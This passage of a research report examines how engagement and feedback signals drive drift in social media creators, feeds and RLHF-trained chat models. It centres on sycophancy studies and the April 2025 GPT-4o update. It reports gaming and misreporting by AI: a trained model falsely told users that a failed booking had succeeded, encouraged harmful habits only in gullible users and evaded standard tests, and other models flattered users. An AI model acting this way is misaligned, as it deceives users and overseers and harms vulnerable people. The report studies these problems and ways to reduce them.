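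To isolate how the weights affect people who post, a platform would have to change the weights for randomly chosen communities whose members mostly read each other, such as language groups. Facebook could have done something like this, because it was already applying its 2020 fix more broadly in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But if it chose those countries because they were tense, comparing them with calmer places would be misleading.

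Posters also act on guesses about what the algorithm rewards. For *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin abusive comments to the top of the discussion, partly in the hope that the algorithm will reward the controversy. The creators knew that pinning these comments might hurt them, and the algorithm may not work the way they hoped. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites other research on creators who adjust their content because they think algorithms favour provocation. A platform could therefore stop rewarding anger and still get angry posts for as long as people believed that anger was rewarded.

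### Changes in pay

X paid users for views from July 2023 until 7 September 2026. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who posts as Murray Hill Guy and typically made $3,000 to $10,000 a month from the scheme. His breakthrough post was a screenshot of a woman cancelling a date because the man wouldn't say how he had voted. It got more than 50 million views and, he says, brought in about half his followers. Since then he has posted mostly about dating. He says he stands by about 80% of his posts and means the rest to provoke. He admitted making up a story about a stranger whose photo he had used.

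X first tried to repair the scheme. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported in July that the company was using its AI system Grok to find accounts that solicited engagement and remove them from the programme. X then called the programme "misaligned" and replaced it with Original Content Rewards, which excludes copied posts and requests for engagement. But the new scheme still pays by views, counting each Premium subscriber once per post, and X accepted Lefkowitz into it on the first day. A simple comparison of posts before and after September would not isolate the effect of the new rules, because X was also changing its ranking weights that autumn.

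Better evidence on pay comes from the Chinese platform Weibo, which began paying users who add corrections to misleading posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compared the next 90 days with a forecast of what would have happened without payment. Weibo had 71% more active contributors than forecast and 140% more substantive annotations, so each contributor wrote about 40% more on average. Annotation quality matched the forecast, and engagement per annotation fell. Like the people in Lindström and colleagues' experiment, these users responded to a higher reward by producing more. The comparison can't rule out other causes from the same period, and the increase in annotations could be anywhere from 85% to 220%.

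Professional producers study their audiences in more detail. The micro-drama makers interviewed for *Audience in the Loop* (2026) consult popularity charts when planning a series, check scripts against platform data and read comments for viewers' reactions. A few teams have started building AI tools to analyse traffic and audience profiles. The more of this work the software does, the closer these teams come to being a system tuned on audience data.

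### Audience capture

Audience capture is the popular term for what happens when a creator gradually takes on the views and tastes of their followers. In *Audience Capture*, Jurg, Tuters and colleagues use the term to describe how audiences influence the political identity of YouTubers, which reverses the usual picture of influencers shaping their followers.

Researchers have measured parts of this process, but apparently not all of it. Ash, Galletta and colleagues analysed transcripts of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a very popular American podcast, and found a pronounced shift in the host's political rhetoric. Until 2020, he often expressed support for the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. This shift in one creator could have come from his audience, but also from his guests, the pandemic or an ordinary change of mind.

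To show audience capture, a study would need the audience's views from before the creator changed, a record of which statements the audience rewarded, and evidence that the creator followed those rewards. It would also have to rule out the reverse explanation, that the creator changed for other reasons and then attracted new followers who agreed. For YouTube, even the basic data have been missing. *TubeCensus* (2026) notes that without a record of channels and their audiences over time, outsiders couldn't study whether rage bait helps creators build a lasting business or eventually tires viewers out. It uses old Internet Archive snapshots to reconstruct channels' subscriber counts, which would supply part of the record.

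The word "capture" also suggests that creators come to believe what they post, which posts alone can't establish. Brady and colleagues make the same reservation about outrage, since they could measure only what people expressed and not what they felt. Emily Hart's operator moved towards divisive captions without sharing her politics. Lefkowitz says that people, himself included, usually act differently online than in person. Researchers could distinguish creators who are performing from those who have been persuaded by asking for their private opinions every few months and comparing the answers with their posts.

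## Sycophancy in chat models trained on human feedback

People who post on social media can look at their likes and decide how far to go along with their audience. A chat model's developer makes that decision for the model by choosing which human reactions to train on and how hard to optimize for them. Even if raters prefer agreeable answers only slightly, this training can make a model much more sycophantic.

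### How choices become a reward

RLHF starts from raters' choices between pairs of answers, but the developer needs a score for each single answer. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise comparisons into ratings:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here *r* is an answer's reward. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in reward from the win rate. If raters choose A 55% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

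The developer then trains the reward model to give rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This means minimizing

loss = average of log(1 + e^(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

The reward model learns to score answers higher when they have traits that preferred answers tend to share, which may include agreement with the user.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximize

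average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that used to be unlikely. A larger β makes this penalty smaller and the optimization stronger. (In the formula for Meta's advertising model, β multiplied the penalty, so a larger value had the opposite effect.)

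Shapira and colleagues work from the exact solution to this problem, which real training only approximates:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 30% of its answers. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, so the reward for agreeing is 0.20 higher. For simplicity, all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β.

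| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

The Price equation, applied to answers instead of posts, gives the same result. When β is 5, an agreeing answer has weight 2.73 and a correcting answer has weight 1, so the mean weight is 1.52. The covariance between agreement and weight is 0.30 × 0.70 × 1.73 = 0.363. Dividing this by 1.52 gives 0.239, so agreement rises by 23.9 percentage points to 53.9%.

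If raters had chosen the correcting answer 55% of the time, the same training would have cut agreement to 14%. The starting rate also matters. If the model had initially agreed in only 2% of its answers, agreement would have risen to about 5%, because so few agreeing answers would have been available for training.

Strong optimization can produce sycophancy even when the reward model favours correction on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, 95% of agreeing answers score −0.2, and the other 5% are so charming that they score 1. The average agreeing answer scores −0.14. With β at 1, agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With β at 5, it rises to 77%, because each charming answer has about 148 times the weight of a correction. A developer who tested only with β at 1 would conclude that the reward was safe.

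Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-*n* selection made answers to those questions more sycophantic as *n* grew, and answers to the other questions less so. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the questions were all designed to elicit sycophancy, so the 30% to 40% doesn't apply to everyday conversations.

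### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the usual source for the claim that human feedback encourages sycophancy. Others had suggested this earlier, but mostly from artificial tests. Sharma and colleagues examined five assistants that people were using, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and then the kind of preference data used to train such assistants.

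All five assistants were sycophantic. They praised an argument more when the user said they liked it and criticized it more when the user said they disliked it. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

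The analysis of preference data used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices by crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. This maximum is close to the five-point preference in the worked example.

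They then used the reward model that had helped train Claude 2 to score responses to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure partly measures a preference for fuller answers, because the bare corrections had no supporting detail and might have lost to any answer that did. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 drafts. The 45% figure is stronger evidence of sycophancy because both answers gave reasons.

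Crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were judging other people's mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt themselves would reward agreement more, because they are more likely to share the misconception. If so, the crowdworkers' choices understate how much a chatbot's own users would reward sycophancy.

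Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic before this training, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

### Preferences, earlier training and AI judges

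The model had already gone through pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text from the internet and other sources, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers. Either stage could make it agreeable, since people often go along with each other in conversation, and the writers of example answers may be overly polite. Sharma and colleagues' result shows that some sycophancy came from these stages, but it doesn't separate their effects.

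Shapira and colleagues found that, on their full set of questions, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version with only supervised fine-tuning. So preference training added to a tendency that was already there, at least for that model and those questions.

How much it adds depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote on two models' answers. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. A language model scored how far each answer agreed with the user.

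| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | "More" as a share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and stress that much of it is appropriate, since users are often right. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral claim. If the data looked like that everywhere, it would be wrong to say simply that raters love flattery.

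The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring, with a margin of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims and 14.2 for valid factual ones. Its voters are real users choosing the answer they like, which fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment's margin for invalid moral claims was −2.3, so its raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

A weak preference in the data can also have a large effect, as the worked example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these choices, so they couldn't measure how much sycophancy each dataset would produce. That would require training a separate copy of one model on each of the three datasets and comparing the results with the untrained copy.

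Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues say their theory supports using feedback from rules or models, because the bias they describe lies in human preferences. But an AI judge needs instructions, which can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for well-meaning values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

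The researchers used these rubrics to train a small Llama model. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with a rubric that favoured the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The copy trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing when training ended. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked these values because a judge applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. With 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

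### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, began withdrawing it three days later, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that too much focus on short-term feedback had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds that the update had introduced an additional reward based on those ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

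An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores answers that correct the user 0.3 higher than answers that agree. With β at 5, training on this signal cuts a model's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 9%. Now suppose users' ratings score agreeing answers 0.5 higher, and the developer adds the two signals together. The main signal still favours correction by 0.3, but agreeing answers now lead by 0.2 overall, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

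OpenAI tested the model before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones required for a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which OpenAI judges by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But training had just optimized the model for thumbs ratings, so good ratings were expected and couldn't show whether the ratings were a good guide.

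Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which hadn't come up explicitly in their tests. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

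OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. The testers' unease would probably count for more under these rules, because qualitative evidence could stop a release.

The explanation for the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish the weights of the signals or compare models trained with and without the thumbs ratings. Meta did make such a comparison in its experiment with heart emojis, which is better evidence that a small extra reward from users can change a chatbot's habits, although the habit in that case was saying goodbye too soon rather than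 sycophancy.

### Learning which users to flatter

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated training on users' ratings for their paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings.

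Within a few rounds, the model behaved badly in all four test settings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In one setting, the user asked the model to book a flight and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Many people in real therapy-like conversations would object to this, so the researchers also tried a mixed population in which only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart by their background descriptions. It encouraged the harmful habits of the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice.

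The 98% did not outweigh the gullible 2% because the model can give each user a different answer. They would have if everyone had to get the same one. The RLHF formula applies to each prompt separately, so encouraging a gullible user does not lower the reward from anyone else, and the highest total reward comes from treating the two groups differently.

This also makes the problem hard to find. If harmful answers went from 0% to 100% among 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only two points. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two with vulnerable users on average, and about one sample in eight would include none. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't use these users' descriptions, showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

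Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather.

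The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote their weaknesses into the experiment. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, although the result held when the model wasn't given this information. The experiment shows what training on ratings can do if a few users reward harmful answers and the model can recognize those users. OpenAI has not reported whether its April update was more flattering to some kinds of users than to others.

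### Sycophancy in personal advice

Sharma and colleagues mostly tested models on questions with right answers. But many people ask chatbots about quarrels and relationships, where a model can flatter someone without saying anything false. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy more broadly, as protecting the user's self-image too much. They compared eight models with people answering the same requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%.

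Some of this is politeness, and the human answers came mostly from Reddit, where people tend to be blunt. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used a stricter measure, the share of answers that explicitly endorse what the user did or plans to do. They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
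|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline claim is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". The 49% figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points from the three sets, although the last set has no human baseline. On general advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. These rates leave out answers that took no explicit position. Typically only about 900 of a model's 3,027 answers to the general requests took a position, so the 87% endorsement rate is not a share of all answers.

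Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to affirm what they had done and the other to disapprove of it.

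| After the sycophantic AI, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The drop in willingness to repair a real conflict was about half a point on the seven-point scale. The researchers also had participants write letters to the other person. In these letters, 75% of participants in the disapproving condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

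Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and, in the live chats, were 13% more inclined to use it again. OpenAI's first remedy after the GPT-4o update was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but people who feel vindicated may stay satisfied for a long time. Training on return visits could favour sycophancy as much as training on thumbs ratings does.

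The main weakness of the experiments is that they compare flattery only with criticism. In the live chats, the disapproving version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the same study). Without a neutral version, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

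People's preference for a flattering chatbot over one that condemned them is also unsurprising. The earlier experiment is better evidence of a taste for flattery, because its choices included a neutral AI and just over half the participants still most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

### Newer models

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. This range suggests that developers can largely train away sycophancy on this test, whatever their raters prefer.

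The models agreed most with people whose messages made them seem unwilling to hear criticism. The average rate of agreement was 34.2% for these messages, compared with 14.0% when the person seemed open to criticism.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the sycophancy rate for every model, from roughly 22% to 29% on average. The increase was 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. These results fit OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only about four points. The users and their profiles were artificial, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often people encounter sycophancy in everyday use.

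A common alternative is the flip rate, or how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects. It can exaggerate sycophancy, because models sometimes change their answers even when the user doesn't object. If a model drops 12% of its correct answers after an objection but also drops 8% after a neutral remark, the objection accounts for only four percentage points. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) corrects for this by pairing each test with a control that changes only the user's message. It covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most ran without visible reasoning, so the results may not apply to the same models when they reason at length before answering.

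Researchers also usually access models through the API, the interface for software developers, whereas most people use an app with its own system prompt and perhaps a memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two. In one test, the researchers describe the same conflict twice, once from each side. A model that absolves both narrators must be wrong at least once, unless nobody was at fault, so the researchers don't have to decide who is right.

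### Reducing sycophancy without needless disagreement

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by changing the reward, the training data or the finished model. Sharma and colleagues used a simple method to change the reward: they inserted a user request for truthful responses before Claude 2's reward model scored an answer. Selecting answers with this version gave more truthful results than using the original. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the preference data so that raters' preference for agreement is not concentrated in cases where the user is wrong. They also suggest withholding the user's profile when the task calls for factual correction.

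Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest change to the reward that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first worked example, a penalty of 0.20 exactly cancels the raters' bias, so agreement stays at 30%. It doesn't fall further because the penalty removes only what preference training would have added. They derived this result mathematically and have not tested it in training, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* selection.

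The penalty requires a program that can detect both agreement and false beliefs. Penalizing all agreement would teach the model to disagree with users who are right. For example, suppose a user's belief is true, the starting model agrees with it 90% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. With β at 5, a penalty of 0.20 would cut agreement to 77%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this opposite error inappropriate pushback, but their main score doesn't count it. Every claim in their test set is false, contested or impossible to verify, so a model that challenged everything would get a perfect 0%. The near-zero rates of some Claude models may reflect good judgment, but researchers would have to test the same models on true claims to be sure.

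The experiments on personal conflicts have a similar limitation. The researchers deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably done little wrong. A chatbot that told them they had behaved unacceptably would mislead them, yet it would score well on a scale that measures willingness to apologize. A developer who optimized for that scale could end up with a model that blames every user.

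Tests of whether a model keeps its answers when users object should include cases where the user is right. Suppose a user objects to each of 100 answers, of which 80 were right and 20 wrong, and suggests the correct answer in those 20 cases. A model that never changes its answer ends with 80 right answers, and one that always does ends with 20. A model that wrongly abandons 10% of its right answers but accepts 70% of the valid corrections ends with 86. On a test that included only the 80 right answers, this last model would score 72, below the 80 of the model that never changes its answer.

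## How the drifts compare

A fair test of sycophancy can use questions with known answers, but there are no known correct answers for a persona's captions or a feed's choice of posts. A comparison of all the cases therefore has to start from what they share: a score, the people who give it, and a process that acts on it.

| System | Score, and who gives it | Who else bears the effects | How the score acts | What holds it back | What changed |
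|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Hart | Views, replays and comments, from fans and opponents | Groups her captions attacked | One person copied successful posts for up to two months | The operator's judgment, Instagram's ban | More divisive captions |
| Reddit personas | Deltas, from the person who posted | Other readers of the thread | Fine-tuning on winning comments, in one of three conditions | The researchers' review | Invented identities, with no proven link to deltas |
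| Chai's characters | Continued conversation, from the user | People the user might otherwise see | Best of four drafts, later also reinforcement learning | At first, the range of the model's own drafts | Longer sessions, more returning users |
| El and Zou's models | Choices, from simulated shoppers, voters and readers | Any real audience | One round of imitating winners | Prompts that asked for accuracy | More wins, mostly small rises in flagged harm |
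| Meta's AdLlama | Clicks, from Facebook users | Competing businesses | Reinforcement learning on about 7 million pairs of texts | Penalties for length and for change, the advertiser's choice | More clicks, accuracy unmeasured |
| Twitter's feed in 2023 | Predicted likes, replies and other actions, by the viewer | People the posts attack | A new ranking at every visit | Negative weights on reports and similar feedback | More anger and out-group animosity |
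| Parties on Facebook | Comments and reshares, from anyone | Opponents | Staff who studied what worked | The party's aims and reputation | More negative posts by some parties' own account, which outside data only partly support |
| Chat models | Choices by paid raters, thumbs from users | People the user asks about | RLHF | A penalty for change, written principles, accuracy tests | More agreement with users, on top of some that was already there |

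Stronger optimization did not reliably produce more visible drift. A student who copied captions by hand ended up with open hostility, while the only measured effect of Meta's reinforcement learning on millions of pairs was more clicks. This is partly because Meta measured so little, and partly because the two projects counted different kinds of reaction.

### Whom the score rewards

The person who rates a chat model's answer is usually its reader or someone standing in for the reader. Contradicting that person risks a lower score, so training favours agreement. A feed that counts replies can gain from showing people what angers them, because an angry reply adds as much to a post's score as a friendly one. A persona can benefit from both approval and anger. Emily Hart's captions pleased her followers and provoked her opponents, and her operator said both groups helped spread the posts.

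Much depends on which reactions count, and whose. For example, suppose 60 followers and 40 opponents see two captions, one friendly and one that attacks the opponents.

| | Friendly caption | Attacking caption |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from followers | 9 | 12 |
| Likes from opponents | 2 | 0 |
| Replies from followers | 2 | 3 |
| Replies from opponents | 1 | 10 |
| Downvotes, all from opponents | 0 | 10 |
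| Score if only replies count | 3 | 13 |
| Score if everyone's likes and downvotes count | 11 | 2 |
| Score if only followers' likes and downvotes count | 9 | 12 |

The attack wins easily on replies. It loses when both groups can vote for or against a caption, and wins again when only followers vote. Measuring approval instead of attention therefore discourages hostility only if the people under attack can vote too.

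Chat models can also harm people who don't rate their output. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person in it doesn't rate the answer. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots left people surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Agreeable chat models and hostile feeds therefore differ less than they first seem to, since harm to people who don't rate the output doesn't change the score of either. El and Zou compare this to a market failure, because the public typically bears the harm from misleading posts and sales pitches, and companies may pay only if a court finds them liable.

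Unlike Emily Hart, a chat model doesn't have to take sides in public. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour agreement with opposite views on the same topic. A model trained on their choices could tell both supporters and opponents of a policy that they are right. Hart could have done that only in private messages, because anyone could read her captions. A public persona has to choose an audience, and hostility towards everyone else may do it little harm.

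### Does the signal decide the direction?

The re-ranking experiment by Milli and colleagues comes close to a direct test, because it changed the ranking score but kept the same readers and pool of tweets. Ranking by what readers said they wanted reduced attacks on the reader's own side but left attacks on the other side about as common. The feed shifted from tweets that provoked readers towards tweets that matched their views, as one would expect if the signal determines the direction of drift.

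The test has weaknesses besides its small pool of tweets. Readers supplied both the ranking and the judgments of hostility, and someone who dislikes a tweet may be quicker to call its author hostile. Nobody spent weeks using the new feed or wrote posts to suit it, so the experiment shows which tweets a signal selects but not how people would adapt to it.

A different way of asking about preferences gave a different result. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults arranged news posts into an ideal feed for an invented activist, free thinker or young conservative. Compared with a ranking by engagement, their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and were about as politically mixed. Both studies measured stated preferences, but the signals are quite different. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves,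 whereas these participants decided what someone else ought to see, from 15 posts that the researchers had balanced in advance.

Users can also state their values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts on X for 19 basic values, such as caring and achievement, and let users set how much each value should count. In 188 feeds re-ranked this way, the average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, which means that two randomly chosen posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

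The signal has a large influence on the direction of drift, but it isn't the only factor. Unsupported numbers became more common in one of El and Zou's models and rarer in the other, although the same simulated audience judged both. The model's starting behavior also matters. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is very little agreement for training to amplify.

### The analogy with RLHF, premise by premise

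The claim that engagement-tuned personas are an instance of the problem seen in RLHF rests on five premises:

1. Someone selects or trains outputs according to people's recorded reactions. Emily Hart's operator and Chai both describe doing this. For Doublespeed, the evidence is a sales pitch.
2. Those reactions differ from what the audience, or the operator, actually wants. The evidence for this is good but concerns feeds and chatbots more than personas.
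3. An unwanted trait is more common among the outputs that score well. Researchers have measured this for agreement in reward models and for anger in Twitter's feed. For Emily Hart's divisive captions, there is only her operator's word.
4. Later outputs inherit the trait. This is nearly automatic when an operator copies posts or a developer trains on them, but a ranking algorithm passes on nothing unless people who post adapt to it.
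5. Nothing else is strong enough to cancel the effect. This varies most from case to case.

If all five premises are true, selection will necessarily spread the trait, even if nobody asked for it. Anyone who disputes this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

The comparison with Chai's characters is direct, because the company trained a reward model on users' behaviour and later used reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues cite Chai's paper as an example of retraining on live users' reactions, and note that recommender systems commonly learn this way. They expect manipulation to emerge whatever the training method, because they see imperfect feedback as its root cause. In their preliminary experiments, a second training method gave similar results.

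Emily Hart's case resembles RLHF less closely. Her operator had view counts but no reward model, so a language model had no learned predictor whose mistakes it could exploit. He also approved every caption. Her case and RLHF both involve selection by a proxy, but hers lacks the over-optimization that filled the replies of Meta's characters with emojis.

### Is engagement what people want?

Perhaps people simply want what they engage with, in which case there is no gap between the proxy and the goal. Kleinberg and colleagues show when this is true and when it isn't. In their model of an impulsive and a reflective self, the averages are:

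net gain per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *v* is the value of an item to the reflective part, *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part wants another, and *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive part.

More tempting content is often better too. Suppose *W* is 1, *q* is 0.9, and *v* rises with temptation, from 1.5 when *p* is 0 to 1.9 as *p* approaches 1.

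| Items that appeal to the impulsive part | Items per visit | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 11 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 14 | 4.2 |
| 89.5% | 18.5 | 0.1 |

At first, users benefit from longer visits. Their gain peaks at 11 items per visit, but a platform that maximized only visit length would keep extending visits until the gain had almost vanished, just before the point where users would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if none of the content is very tempting and all of it has about the same value. The objection therefore holds for only some platforms.

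The news study offers evidence of a gap between the two kinds of preference. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

The study can't show how common such gaps are, partly because it left out four people who had none. It also defined a gap loosely, as engaging with a low-quality post after giving that type of content one coin or less. An even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. The comparison of whole groups is more convincing than the count of individuals.

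People say they want accuracy from AI too. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. They randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an unmodified one, an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic ones. Half the participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and the other half got feedback on emails they had written.

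In a separate test, simulated users kept pressing the models to accept wrong answers. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

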